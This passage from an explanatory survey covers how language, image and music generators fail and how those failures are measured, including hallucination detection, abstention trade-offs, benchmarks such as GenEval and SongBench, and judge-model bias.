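About 62% of the errors were recoverable, 36% were persistent and 2% involved doubt expressed by the model. When the researchers added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know", only 4% were persistent and 32% involved doubt. The instruction is very easy to add, but its effect may be smaller than it appears. A single admission of doubt among all the variations was enough to move a question into the doubt group, so the model may still have fabricated an answer most of the time.

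The label "recoverable" is also generous. For the typical recoverable error, only 17% of paraphrases produced the correct answer in Gemma 3 12B and 13% in Llama 3.1 8B. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, and a user who tried two or three phrasings would often not get a correct one. Ten paraphrases gave nearly the same classification as 30, which makes the test practical for researchers.

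Kim and colleagues then re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on these two models, giving the methods only the original questions. The table covers the seven that rely on signs of uncertainty. "Missed" is the share of wrong answers that a method failed to flag, and "corrected" is the share of flagged wrong answers that it turned into correct answers. The last two columns use the classification that included the "I don't know" instruction.

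| Type of wrong answer | Missed | Corrected | Missed (with instruction) | Corrected (with instruction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | 35.6% | 29.5% | 35.9% | 30.4% |
| Persistent | 34.2% | 3.9% | 50.4% | 2.2% |
| Expressed doubt | 22.9% | 0.0% | 30.8% | 0.4% |

Methods that rely on uncertainty corrected nearly a third of the recoverable errors they flagged and almost none of the persistent ones. They were best at flagging answers when the model had already expressed doubt, which is when a warning is least useful. A developer could therefore report a good detection rate even if the detector missed half of the confident, persistent errors. The differences in detection are less certain than those in correction because detection rates varied greatly between methods.

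Kim and colleagues report that the gap in correction also appeared for methods that do not rephrase anything, such as those that change how the model uses its internal activity. This partly answers the objection that the gap is true by definition, since a persistent error is one that no rephrasing fixes. But a question that a model never gets right in dozens of attempts is probably harder for any method, so the gap may partly reflect difficulty.

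Methods that supplied external knowledge did best on persistent errors, correcting about 20% of those they flagged. This is low for methods that should provide the missing fact, and Kim and colleagues suspect that the added material often did not contain it. Among signs of uncertainty, the model's internal activity was the most useful for detecting persistent errors, while comparing several answers worked best for correcting recoverable ones. This is consistent with semantic entropy's inability to detect an error that the model repeats every time. The re-evaluation used two small, open models and short trivia questions answered without documents, so the percentages may not apply to a leading chatbot with web search.

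### Fewer errors or more answers

Evaluating a system that can abstain requires two measures, the share of questions it answers (coverage) and the share of those answers that are wrong (risk). Zhang and colleagues compare a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first hallucinates on 0.05% of all questions and the second on 8%, but the first gives only about 5 correct answers per hundred questions, compared with 72 for the second. The second might do just as well as the first if it answered only the 5% of questions on which its confidence was highest, so the first is not necessarily better at identifying which of its answers are correct.

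A separate confidence score lets a developer choose a point between these extremes by moving the threshold. Zhang and colleagues' results on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA show what is lost with each step for one such system, Qwen3-8B with accuracy training and a probe. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

| Questions answered | Wrong share of answers | Correct per 100 questions | Wrong per 100 questions |
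|---|---|---|---|
| 46.0% | 3.1% | 44.6 | 1.4 |
| 60.2% | 5.8% | 56.7 | 3.5 |
| 76.7% | 13.4% | 66.4 | 10.3 |
| 79.1% | 14.8% | 67.4 | 11.7 |

Raising coverage from 46% to 60% adds about 12 correct answers and 2 wrong ones, which most users would accept. Raising it again to 77% adds about 10 correct answers and 7 wrong ones, which might be acceptable for casual trivia but not for a legal brief. Going from 77% to 79% adds more wrong answers than correct ones.

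TruthRL gives a developer much less control. Zhang and colleagues retrained it with three different rewards for abstaining, and in eight of nine cases the share of questions it answered varied by less than 5 percentage points. GracefulRL's instructions offer more choice, but only among the levels of caution used in training.

A threshold also cannot make up for missing knowledge. On PopQA, a harder set of questions, the same Qwen3-8B system answered only 19% at its strictest reported setting, and 24% of those answers were still wrong.

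## What do image generators get wrong?

Image generators can produce pictures that fail to match the prompt, show something physically impossible, or present false information, such as a chart with the wrong numbers. These failures have different causes, and a test that detects one can miss the others. Image generators also have no equivalent of a language model's "I don't know" answer, so a generator prompted for seven flamingos has to draw some number of them, even if that number is wrong.

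### Counts, colors and positions

*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) contains 800 prompts built from simple parts. "Four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven: two counts, two attributes, two objects and a spatial relation. People checked a sample of pictures from eight models part by part. Qwen-Image did best, using prompts that a language model had expanded. It got 85.3% of the parts right, but every part right in only 35.8% of its pictures. That is close to the roughly 38% expected if errors were independent, given 3 to 10 parts per prompt and an 85.3% chance of getting each part right.

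The leading models drew the requested objects reliably but had trouble with counts, positions and actions such as "chasing". Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99% of the time and put them in the right relative positions 60% of the time.

The way a prompt enters the network helps explain these errors. Each region of the picture can draw on the embeddings of all the words, and no fixed rule ties "white" to the bicycles rather than the cows. The network has to learn such pairings from captions, so a color can end up on the wrong object. Many of the attribute errors in GenEval 2 were of this kind. Counting is hard because a diffusion model develops the whole picture at once, with no separate step for counting the flamingos. Broad shapes form early, so an eighth bird that starts to appear then is probably hard to remove later.

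Negation is difficult for image generators because captions usually describe what a picture contains. The word "cars" nearly always accompanies pictures of cars, so a prompt for "a street with no cars" may produce some. GenEval 2 has no negated prompts, so it doesn't measure how common this error is. The closest evidence comes from *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026), a test made of very hard prompts. Some contradict common sense, such as a football team with the lowest score celebrating its loss. The best image generator fully satisfied 27.8% of these.

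### Why a hand can have six fingers

Badly drawn hands are the most common visible defect in several collections of flawed pictures. They appear in 60% and 63% of the images in two of the five collections that *ArtifactLens* (2026) compares. Models draw hands with six fingers even though hardly any training photographs show one. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* attributes such errors to the way a diffusion model handles modes, which are clusters of similar training examples. The model smooths over the gaps between neighboring clusters, so some of its output belongs to none of them.

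The simplest demonstration uses numbers instead of pictures. Researchers trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers from three tight clusters, centered on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. A number like 1.5 practically never occurs in the data, because it is ten standard deviations from the nearest center. When the model generated 100 million numbers, some fell in the gaps between the clusters.

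The cause lies in what the model learns about removing noise. At each point it estimates the score, which is the slope of the logarithm of the probability. The score acts as a pull toward more probable values. For a single cluster with center *m* and standard deviation *s*, it is

score at *x* = (*m* − *x*) ÷ *s*²

At 1.49, the cluster at 1 alone would give a score of (1 − 1.49) ÷ 0.0025, or −196. The cluster at 2 pulls slightly the other way, which brings the score to about −189. At 1.51 the score is +189. By the end of denoising, the correct score therefore rises by almost 380 between 1.49 and 1.51. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions, so the learned score changes more gradually and is too weak around 1.5. A number in that region may still be there when denoising ends.

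When the researchers used the true score instead of the learned one, no numbers fell in the gaps, which is strong evidence that smoothing causes such numbers. More training data and more denoising steps each made them rarer. Moving the third cluster from 3 to 4 made them much rarer in the widened gap.

An image generator can produce a sharp picture of an impossible hand by interpolating between two real hands in its internal representation, whereas averaging their pixels would give a blur. Researchers trained a model on simple images that contained a triangle, a square and a pentagon at most once each, and about 5% of its output repeated a shape. They trained another on 5,000 clear photographs of hands against a white background, and it still drew extra or missing fingers, so hidden or tiny hands in the training photographs cannot be the only cause. But the hand experiment does not prove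 that interpolation is the cause, because nobody knows the true score for hands (the gradient of the log probability density, which the model learns to approximate).

Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, tested whether smoothness in the learned score causes hallucinations. When they deliberately made the score smoother, they got more impossible numbers. For hands, errors in the score accounted for 44% of the variation in hallucinations, so other causes probably matter too. Training with a penalty on smoothness cut impossible pictures by up to about a quarter.

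Eliminating interpolation entirely would be a mistake because, as *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) points out, it can also produce wanted combinations of attributes that the training data lack. A more selective remedy is to filter out images for which the model's prediction of the final image keeps changing late in denoising, a sign that the picture is impossible. In the 2024 study, such a filter removed 80% of the faulty hands and kept 81% of the good ones. Of the study's 88 good and 40 faulty hands, it would leave about 71 good and 8 faulty, cutting the faulty share from 31% to 10%.

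### Shadows and light

Image generators can draw realistic shadows that point the wrong way. Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues (2026), in *Shedding Light*, used photographs of rooms in which a flash lit a gray ball from a known direction. They covered the ball and had 16 models redraw it. The shading on the new ball shows which direction the light appears to come from.

Lighting accuracy did not improve across the models, which came out over four years. They tended to light the ball from the front, and their errors were larger the further the real light was from that position. This suggests that they default to a common arrangement when they cannot infer the real one. Most of them changed the lighting appropriately from one place in a room to another, so they do use some information from the scene. The test covers only indoor scenes with one main light.

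### False charts and diagrams

*ImagenWorld* (2026) describes generated pie charts whose percentages do not add up to 100, receipts whose totals do not match the items, and legends that do not match the plotted data. An image generator learns what receipts look like, and it can draw one without adding up the prices. Training penalizes a wrong digit only slightly, because a total of $47.20 looks almost the same as $41.20. The penalty is also small for a map that puts a city on the wrong side of a river or a caption that gives the wrong year.

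Garbled lettering used to be a sign that a diagram was unreliable. Fortune's *OpenAI releases new image model* (2025) credits Google's Nano Banana Pro, released in November 2025, with handling text cleanly and producing diagrams that made sense. Generated diagrams still contain many errors, and legible labels make them harder to notice. In two tests of diagrams that Hu and colleagues cite, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 fully satisfied 74.6% of the tasks in GenExam, which covers school subjects such as biology and history, and Nano Banana Pro got 53.7% of the mathematical drawings in MathGen right.

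### How GenEval went out of date

GenEval, from 2023, became a standard test of how well images match their prompts. Its 553 prompts specify one or two objects, a color, a position or a count from two to four. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds. A second model, CLIP, classifies the color inside the box, and the software calculates positions from the boxes' coordinates.

GenEval's detector learned from a set of photographs in which dining tables usually appear from above, with people or chairs around them. When a newer image generator drew a table differently, the detector labeled it a bench, and GenEval marked the picture wrong. Kamath and colleagues collected more than 23,000 human judgments to measure how common such errors had become. The results table gives the percentage of prompts each model satisfied when the prompts were not expanded.

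| Model | GenEval, automatic | GenEval, people | GenEval 2, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022) | 44.8 | 42.5 | 2.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (2024) | 69.6 | 77.0 | 14.3 |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 81.4 | 92.4 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (2025) | 75.4 | 93.1 | 31.0 |

GenEval's automatic score for Gemini was 17.7 points too low. It also scored Qwen-Image 6 points above Gemini, while people put Gemini slightly ahead. Papers often announce gains of 2 or 3 points on this test, but these are meaningless if the measurement error is that large. *EPIC* (2026), a later paper on a method for correcting pictures, had GPT-5.5 review 227 of its images that GenEval had marked wrong, and GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them correct.

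### Asking questions about a picture

Most newer tests use a vision-language model, which gives written answers to questions about a picture. TIFA, an early method, uses a language model to turn the prompt into several questions, then counts the correct answers. VQAScore uses a single question, whether the picture shows the whole prompt, and the score is the probability of "Yes".

GenEval 2 uses a model to estimate the probability that an image gets each part of the prompt right. It combines the probabilities with a geometric mean, so a single failure lowers the score more than it would lower an ordinary average. If the probabilities for three parts are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10, their ordinary average is 0.67 but their geometric mean is 0.45. This method agreed with people better than TIFA or VQAScore did. Its agreement also declined less on pictures from image generators newer than the judging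 model, though it may eventually worsen.

Models used to judge generated images also make mistakes. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon, 2024) found that on difficult natural errors, question-based methods did not clearly beat CLIPScore, which only compares the embeddings of the prompt and the picture. On 117 hard questions in GenOlympiad, a judge that only looked at the picture agreed with people 68.4% of the time. Agreement rose to 91.5% when software first had the judge mark the evidence, for example by drawing a box around every die, and then did the counting.

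According to *Where Did the Light Come From?* (2026), open vision-language models preferred a picture with a correct shadow to one with no shadow 80% of the time. When the alternative was a shadow pointing the wrong way, they chose correctly 51% of the time, about as often as by guessing. If used to judge generated images, these models would miss many of the lighting errors that Giroux and colleagues measured.

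### Votes and the Fréchet distance

Human votes avoid these problems but measure preference more than accuracy, because a voter can choose the more attractive picture without counting the dice. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* shows people pairs of pictures without naming the models, and converts their votes into Elo ratings, as in chess. OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 leads with 1195, and Nano Banana Pro is eleventh with 1100. On the usual Elo scale, people would prefer GPT Image 2.5 to Nano Banana Pro about 63% of the time. On GenOlympiad, however, Nano Banana Pro is well ahead of GPT Image 2.5.

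The Fréchet inception distance (FID), a much older measure, compares a whole set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. A network called Inception turns every picture into an embedding, and the distance is

‖*m* − *m*′‖² + Tr(*C* + *C*′ − 2(*CC*′)^½)

*m* is the average embedding of the real pictures and *m*′ that of the generated ones, so the first term measures how far apart the two averages are. *C* and *C*′ are the covariance matrices, tables of how much each number in the embedding varies and how the numbers vary together. Tr, the trace, adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The second term is zero when the two sets vary in the same way. If the embedding were a single number with standard deviations *s* and *s*′, the formula would reduce to (*m* − *m*′)² + (*s* − *s*′)². If the real pictures had an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated ones an average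 of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, the distance would be 1, entirely because the generated pictures vary less.

The formula does not include the prompt, so the distance would stay the same if every picture went to the wrong user. The distance can also miss impossible pictures, because it uses only averages and covariances. Suppose half the real values are 1 and half are 3, while the generated values follow a bell curve with the same average, 2, and the same standard deviation, 1. The distance is zero, yet about 63% of the generated values lie between 1.1 and 2.9, where no real values lie. Giroux and colleagues add that Inception was trained on ImageNet, a collection too limited to represent the variety of the world.

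### Which failures remain in late 2026?

Image generators now rarely get simple prompts wrong. When prompts from the original GenEval benchmark were expanded, people judged 96.7% of the images from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, an August 2025 model, to be correct. The remaining failures are mostly in structure and physics. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu et al., 2026) tested 18 models using a judge trained on ratings from 80 art professionals. GPT Image 2 had the highest overall score, about 65 out of 100, but no model reached 44 on physical logic, human anatomy, animals, or contact between people and objects.

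GenOlympiad's 801 prompts are even harder. They include one for 23 dice that add up to 131 and another for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which each system met every requirement.

| System | All | Text | Quantities | Space | Physics | Symbols | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 41.5 | 17.1 | 11.2 | 13.1 | 25.6 | 10.5 |
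| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 15.1 | 19.0 | 10.4 | 9.9 | 13.8 | 18.9 | 2.5 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 30.4 | 13.2 | 18.4 | 8.1 | 20.5 | 6.8 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0 | 62.2 | 24.3 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 30.4 | 17.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 40.5 | 65.4 | 40.8 | 26.7 | 25.6 | 45.5 | 27.5 |

"Symbols" covers circuits, molecules and sheet music, and "world facts" includes flags and time zones. Hu and colleagues chose prompts that are difficult for current models, so the failure rates do not apply to everyday use. They also left out pictures in which the judge could not find the evidence. This happened more often with weaker models, so the real gap between weak and strong models may be wider.

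Progress has been uneven. From GPT-Image-1 to GPT-Image-2.5, OpenAI's overall score rose from 5.2 to 14.9. Its score for text rose from 11.4 to 30.4, but its score for world facts rose only from 3.9 to 6.8. Hu and colleagues did not test OpenAI's newer Images 2.6.

### Planning, checking and training

Captions from the web often omit counts, colors and positions, so developers replace many of them in the training data with detailed captions written by a model. Users' prompts are usually shorter than these captions, but a language model can expand the prompts to match. On the GenEval 2 benchmark, expanding prompts raised the share of fully correct pictures from 15.3% to 29.5% for FLUX.1-dev, an open model from 2024, but only from 31.0% to 32.3% for Gemini. These results show the benefit of longer prompts, not of the detailed training captions.

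A capable language model can also solve part of the task before drawing starts. For example, it can choose 23 numbers that add up to 131 and put them in the prompt, so the image generator only has to draw them. Rewriting by GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled GPT-Image-2.5's score on GenOlympiad, while PromptEnhancer-32B, a specialized rewriting model, left it at 15.1. On spatial prompts, however, the score fell from 18.4 to 12.5 with planning in words. Duke University's *A New Top Banana* (2026) describes GPT Image 2 as already planning its layout before it draws. If GPT-Image-2.5 does too, the gain from rewriting means that its built-in planning is far from complete.

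GPT-6 Astra did better by writing a program that draws the picture. A loop that runs 35 times draws exactly 35 objects, and a program can calculate the total on a receipt. Code is therefore better for charts and diagrams, but its pictures are less attractive, scoring 4.61 out of 10 for looks compared with 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5.

Another remedy is to generate several pictures and use a checker to pick the best. If a model satisfies a prompt one time in three and the attempts are independent, nine attempts will include at least one correct picture 97% of the time. *Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text-to-Visual Generation* (Li, 2024) reports that choosing among three to nine pictures by VQAScore improved human ratings two to three times as much as choosing with models trained to predict people's preferences. The method cannot fix errors that the checker misses, such as a shadow pointing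 the wrong way.

Developers can also train the image generator on pairs of better and worse pictures. The two pictures are usually generated separately, so they differ in many ways and teach the generator little about hands. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences*, instead made more than 10,000 pairs by taking good pictures and damaging one body part in each. On 500 prompts designed to test anatomy, training on these pairs cut the share of FLUX.1-dev's pictures with an anatomical error from 41.7% to 28.9%, while training on ordinary pairs cut it only to 41.5%. For SDXL, a model from 2023, the damaged-picture pairs cut the share from 87.3% to 76.4%.

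Standard direct preference optimization on the damaged pairs did almost as well on anatomy (29.3%) but made the pictures worse overall, because it kept widening the gap between the good and bad versions. The researchers avoided this by limiting the gap and giving extra weight to the damaged area. Their automatic judge matched human judgments in 82% of cases, and human reviewers also found fewer errors after the training. But more than a quarter of FLUX.1-dev's pictures still had an error.

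## What do music generators get wrong?

Like image generators, music generators can ignore part of a prompt or produce something that turns out to be incoherent on closer inspection. Software can check the lyrics, key and beat fairly easily by comparing the recording with the request. Measuring whether a three-minute song is coherent or sounds good is much harder, and the scores developers use for this often differ from listeners' judgments.

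### Altered lyrics

To check the words of a generated song, researchers run speech recognition on the singing and compare the result with the supplied lyrics. They convert both to phonemes, the separate sounds of speech ("cat" has three), and calculate

phoneme error rate = (substitutions + omissions + additions) ÷ phonemes in the lyrics

Speech recognition also makes errors when transcribing human singers. *MIDI-Informed Singing Accompaniment Generation in a Compositional Song Pipeline* (2026) reports an error rate of 5.9% on high-quality recordings of people singing, so a generated song with a similar rate may contain few real mistakes.

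*HeartMuLa* (2026) and *YuE2* (2026) each introduce a song generator and compare it with others, but they report very different error rates for the same systems.

| Song generator | Rate in *HeartMuLa* | Rate in *YuE2* |
|---|---|---|
| Suno v4.5 | 31% | 5.8% |
| Suno v5 | 15% | 8.1% |
| HeartMuLa | 13% | 10.7% |

The studies used different lyrics, and the YuE2 study generated two songs per prompt and kept the one with fewer errors. Extra singing may also explain part of the gap in error rates. *SongBloom* (2025) notes that Suno v4.5 tends to repeat the chorus at the end even when the lyrics do not include the repeat. If the lyrics have 1,000 phonemes and the song repeats a 200-phoneme chorus, the extra phonemes count as errors and the error rate is 20%, even if every word is clear.

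In the YuE2 team's test, the newest systems come close to the rate for human singing. Suno v6 has a rate of 7.6%, and the open models ACE-Step 1.5 and MiniMax Music 3 have rates of 7.5% and 6.3%. But MiniMax Music 2.6, a commercial model, still has a rate of 24.6%.

### Keys, beats and instruments

A generated song may match the requested key by chance. Wang (2026), in *Beyond Prompted Agreement*, therefore generated clips with and without each instruction, keeping the rest of the prompt and the random seed the same. Detection software then estimated each clip's key and beats per bar.

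Music generators sometimes produce music in the wrong key. When the prompt specified one of the 24 major and minor keys, ACE-Step 1.5 produced that key in 66.7% of clips and Stable Audio 3 in 67.4%, compared with 5.5% and 2.9% when the prompt did not mention a key. A third model, LeVo2, produced the requested key only 5.5% of the time. Some of the apparent failures may be detection errors, since the software used to identify keys agreed with experts on about 80% of clips.

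Instructions about the beat had a stranger effect. Most pop songs have four beats in a bar, while waltzes have three. The table shows how many of 64 clips had each number of beats.

| Model | Instruction | Three beats | Four beats | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Audio 3 | None | 1 | 62 | 1 |
| Stable Audio 3 | 3/4 time | 31 | 9 | 24 |
| Stable Audio 3 | 4/4 time | 16 | 36 | 12 |
| ACE-Step 1.5 | None | 1 | 52 | 11 |
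| ACE-Step 1.5 | 3/4 time | 17 | 21 | 26 |
| ACE-Step 1.5 | 4/4 time | 0 | 55 | 9 |

Asking Stable Audio 3 for four beats made four beats much less common. One person listened to five sets of clips, a very small check, and heard a change in the same direction. In a smaller test, replacing "4/4 time signature" with "four beats per bar" raised the success rate from 47.9% to 81.3%. But "three beats per bar" never produced three beats, so the number in this wording mostly had no effect.

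YuE2 writes a score before it produces audio. Its recordings were within 8% of the score's tempo 98.7% of the time, and their chord sequences had a similarity of 0.92 to the written ones, where 1 is identical. These figures measure how closely the model follows its own score, which may not match what the user asked for. When the researchers changed some of the chords, the new recording had the right chord for about 80% of the edited passage.

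These studies make it harder to assess whether generators use the requested instruments. *YuE2* combines instruments with genre, mood, voice, tempo and key in a single score for following the prompt. Suno v6 gets 4.63 out of 5 and HeartMuLa 3.49, but these scores don't measure how often a requested instrument, such as a saxophone, is missing.

### Why long-range structure is hard

A typical pop song returns to its chorus several times, often with small changes. To do this, a music generator has to connect moments that are far apart in its data. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) gives the example of MusicGen, a 2023 model whose codec divides each second of sound into 50 frames and describes each frame with four tokens, or 200 tokens per second.

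At 200 tokens per second, a three-minute song has 36,000 tokens, about as many as a 27,000-word novella. If the chorus starts at 0:45 and returns at 1:45, the second chorus begins 12,000 tokens after the first. Even though MusicGen predicts four tokens at a time, the song would take about 9,000 steps, and a mistake in an early step can affect every later step.

The training penalty also does little to make the model learn the form of a song. A model can predict most tokens fairly well from the last few seconds, because notes continue or drum patterns repeat. Many music generators also work with clips of 10 to 47 seconds, which are too short to show how a whole song develops. Diffusion models don't predict token by token, but they still have to relate distant parts of a long compressed recording.

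According to Modrzejewski and colleagues, no accepted measure can distinguish a coherent three-minute song from one that drifts but sounds plausible at each moment. A grid that plots how similar each moment is to every other can show a song's structure, with repeated sections appearing as stripes or blocks. *MusicLayout* (2026) uses such plots as illustrations but does not compute a numerical score from them.

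The alternative is to ask people, or to train a model to predict their ratings. Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *SongBench*, trained a judge on 11,717 songs that music professionals had rated from 1 to 10. These are some of the judge's scores:

| Song generator | Structure | Vocals | Instruments | Mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffRhythm 2 (open) | 5.02 | 5.24 | 5.10 | 4.72 |
| ACE-Step 1.5 (open) | 6.09 | 6.17 | 6.37 | 6.12 |
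| Suno v4.5 | 6.72 | 6.94 | 6.83 | 6.56 |
| Suno v5 | 6.81 | 7.28 | 7.13 | 6.96 |
| Mureka V8 | 6.84 | 7.26 | 7.18 | 6.88 |

Between Suno v4.5 and v5, the score for structure rose by 0.09 and the score for mixing by 0.40. This is weak evidence that sound is improving faster than structure, because the judge's structure scores for whole systems differ from the experts' by about 0.8 on average, far more than the 0.09 gain. The comparison also doesn't include scores for human recordings, so it doesn't show how far the best generators are from professional songs.

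### Audible artifacts

Some defects come from compression. MusicGen's codec stores 2,200 bits per second of sound, while an uncompressed 16-bit recording at the same sampling rate needs 512,000. The decoder must reconstruct the rest. Modrzejewski and colleagues list high frequencies, the stereo image and phase (the alignment of sound waves in time) as common losses in heavily compressed systems. A low sampling rate also removes high frequencies. SongGen, an open model from 2025, produces 16,000 samples per second, which cannot represent sound above 8,000 hertz, so cymbals lose much of their brightness.

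Newer models produce 44,100 or 48,000 audio samples per second, and open models can now compete with commercial services on sound quality. In a blind listening test, the YuE2 team generated eight songs per prompt and entered the best. Listeners preferred the audio quality of these songs over songs from six commercial systems 58.9% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

Automatic scores for sound quality differ little between music generators. All the generators compared in *YuE2* score between 7.9 and 8.4 for production quality on Meta's AudioBox Aesthetics. SongBloom scores 8.15, slightly higher than Suno v6, but the SongBench judge gives SongBloom 4.2 overall and Suno v6 6.6.

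### Metrics that listeners disagree with

For years the standard automatic measure was the Fréchet audio distance, which applies the formula used for images to embeddings of recordings. The result depends on the embedding network and on the reference collection of real music, so distances from different papers are not comparable. The measure also corresponds only weakly to what listeners prefer.

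Another common score measures how well a recording matches its prompt, as CLIPScore does for images. It often uses CLAP, a network that was not made specifically for music. If a developer uses the same network to guide the generator and to score it, neither the guidance nor the score will reflect distinctions that the network misses.

Kader and Karmaker (2025), in *A Survey on Evaluation Metrics for Music Generation*, object that measures of statistical distance from a reference collection have no meaningful threshold for good music. A dull, out-of-tune piece can resemble the collection statistically. Newer distance measures agree better with human preferences, but Modrzejewski and colleagues note that one of them, MAD, was validated on a single set of preferences.

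Listening tests have problems too. Kader and Karmaker describe one study that defined "musicality" as being melodious and harmonious, and another that defined it as consistency and clear structural development. A system could do well on one definition and badly on the other. Lerch and colleagues conclude that inconsistent methods make it essentially impossible to compare results between studies, and they question whether researchers can measure the field's progress. A year later, there is still no standard procedure for testing full songs.

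A judge model trained on expert ratings can still give higher scores to songs that listeners like less. The SongBench judge gave YuE2's best-of-eight songs an average of 6.96 and Suno v6's songs 6.56, but listeners preferred Suno v6 in 59.3% of their judgments and YuE2 in 31.6%. The comparison was also biased toward YuE2, because the researchers had used the judge's musicality score to choose its best songs.

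### Genre as a shortcut for quality

SongEval, an older judge model, predicts how people would rate a song's aesthetics. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Genre Bias or Aesthetic Perception?*, found that its predictions depend partly on how much a song sounds like pop. Of the 2,399 generated songs it was trained on, 1,131 were pop and only 67 were jazz. People rated the pop songs 3.50 on average and the jazz songs 2.44. The gap may have reflected how well the generators handled each genre, but SongEval applied the same pattern to real recordings.

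SongEval's quality scores averaged about 3.5 for pop and less than 2.5 for jazz on a collection with 50 real recordings from each of ten genres. The researchers then trained a classifier to recognize pop. Its ranking of the recordings by how much they resembled pop had a correlation of 0.81 with SongEval's quality ranking, and 0.88 on a second collection. Real pop recordings could be better, so the researchers also compared SongEval's choices with people's. Between a pop song and a jazz song, people picked pop 46% of the time, while SongEval picked it 62% of the time.

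To correct this, Zhang and colleagues retrained the judge with one penalty that gives more weight to large errors and another that discourages unequal accuracy across genres. This reduced the shortcut but did not remove it, with the correlations with pop falling from 0.81 to 0.62 and from 0.88 to 0.68. Agreement with human choices rose only from 68.7% to 71.5%. The corrected judge picked pop over jazz as often as people did, but its preference for pop over classical music grew from 81% to 84%, compared with 67.5% for people.

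The bias can spread when developers use such a judge to choose training data. A filter that kept only songs scoring above 3 would probably discard most of the jazz and keep most of the pop. If the judge's scores were used as a reward, the more pop-like of two jazz songs could score higher, and training would then push the generator toward jazz that sounds like pop. Zhang and colleagues warn of this effect but did not train a generator to test it.

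SongEval is also poorly suited to preference training, which usually compares songs from the same model. Wu and colleagues found that on such pairs, SongEval agreed with experts 43% of the time for LeVo and 55% for Suno, when guessing would give 50%. Their own judge agreed with experts 64% and 62% of the time.

HeartMuLa shows how using a metric in training can distort later evaluations with that metric. Its developers used SongEval and AudioBox to filter data and build preference pairs. In the YuE2 team's comparison, HeartMuLa has the highest SongEval average, 4.55, ahead of Suno v5 at 4.36. On SongBench, which HeartMuLa's developers do not report using in training, it scores below Suno v5, 6.25 to 6.87.

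### Planning, chords and preference training

When a model writes a plan first, related parts of a song are fewer tokens apart in the plan than in the audio. YuE2 writes a text score with the melody, chords and sections, then produces 25 tokens per second that describe the music in more detail, or 4,500 for three minutes. A final stage turns these into sound. The model can also skip the score, so listeners compared songs made with and without one. They preferred the songs with a score in 49.3% of 211 judgments and those without in 34.6%. They also preferred the chord progressions of the songs with a score, by 39% to 21%.

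That test did not cover the order or return of sections. Two studies address structure more directly, but the systems they compare differ in more than planning. In *MusicWeaver* (2025), 20 participants rated music made from a plan as more coherent than music from the strongest competitor. In *Segment-Factorized Full-Song Generation on Symbolic Piano Music*, Chen, Tan and Yang (2025) generated piano pieces one section at a time, with each section drawing only on related earlier ones. Participants judged these pieces to be better structured than those from an earlier method.

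The stage that turns a plan into sound usually learns from correct plans, but in use it receives plans with mistakes. A model may also be unable to carry out a plan. When *PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* (2025) tested a layout in which the verse had to return later in the song, none of the outputs had a coherent melody at that point.

Supplying a melody and chords gives the user more control but can make the music worse. The YuE2 team generated new versions of 948 existing songs in different styles, then used software to search for other recordings of each song.

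| Input besides lyrics and style | Top match was the right song | SongBench musicality |
|---|---|---|
| Melody and chords | 71.3% | 5.10 |
| Melody only | 67.3% | 5.49 |
| Neither | 0.3% | 5.69 |

The original chords may not suit the new style, which could explain why the score for musicality rises without them. *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines* (2025) found a similar trade-off when it changed MusicGen's internal activity to produce a particular key. Doubling the strength of the change raised accuracy from 48% to 62%, but the music matched its text prompt less closely and was less similar to the reference recordings.

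Preference training has become common. Modrzejewski and colleagues count 11 song generators that use it or a related form of reinforcement learning, out of 25 first released in 2025 and 2026. Comparing finished systems cannot show how much this training helps, because the systems also differ in size and training data. Some developers pair versions of a song and use phoneme errors to choose the preferred one, so the model learns to favor the version closer to the lyrics. This reward does not depend on anyone's taste in genres, but it would teach the model not to repeat a chorus that the user wrote only once.

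## How do language models misrepresent groups of people?

A language model that screens job applications could mark an applicant down because of a name, much as the judge model SongEval gave jazz lower scores than pop partly because of its genre. Language models can also repeat stereotypes, favor one side of a political argument, or work better in some languages than in others. Most tests for these biases use questions that invite a stereotyped guess, prompts that differ in one detail about a person, word associations, or comparisons of longer pieces of writing.

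### Questions without an answer

Parrish and colleagues' *BBQ* (2021), short for Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, covers nine kinds of social bias relevant in the United States. One question describes two book club organizers, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old, and asks who was forgetful. The correct answer is "unknown". Another version adds that the 22-year-old could not remember some members' names, so the correct answer becomes the 22-year-old. BBQ needs both versions because, as *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) points out, a model that always answered "unknown" would otherwise appear unbiased.

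*MASCRDM* (2026) gives this formula for bias on the ambiguous questions:

bias score = 100 × (1 − accuracy) × (2*r* − 1)

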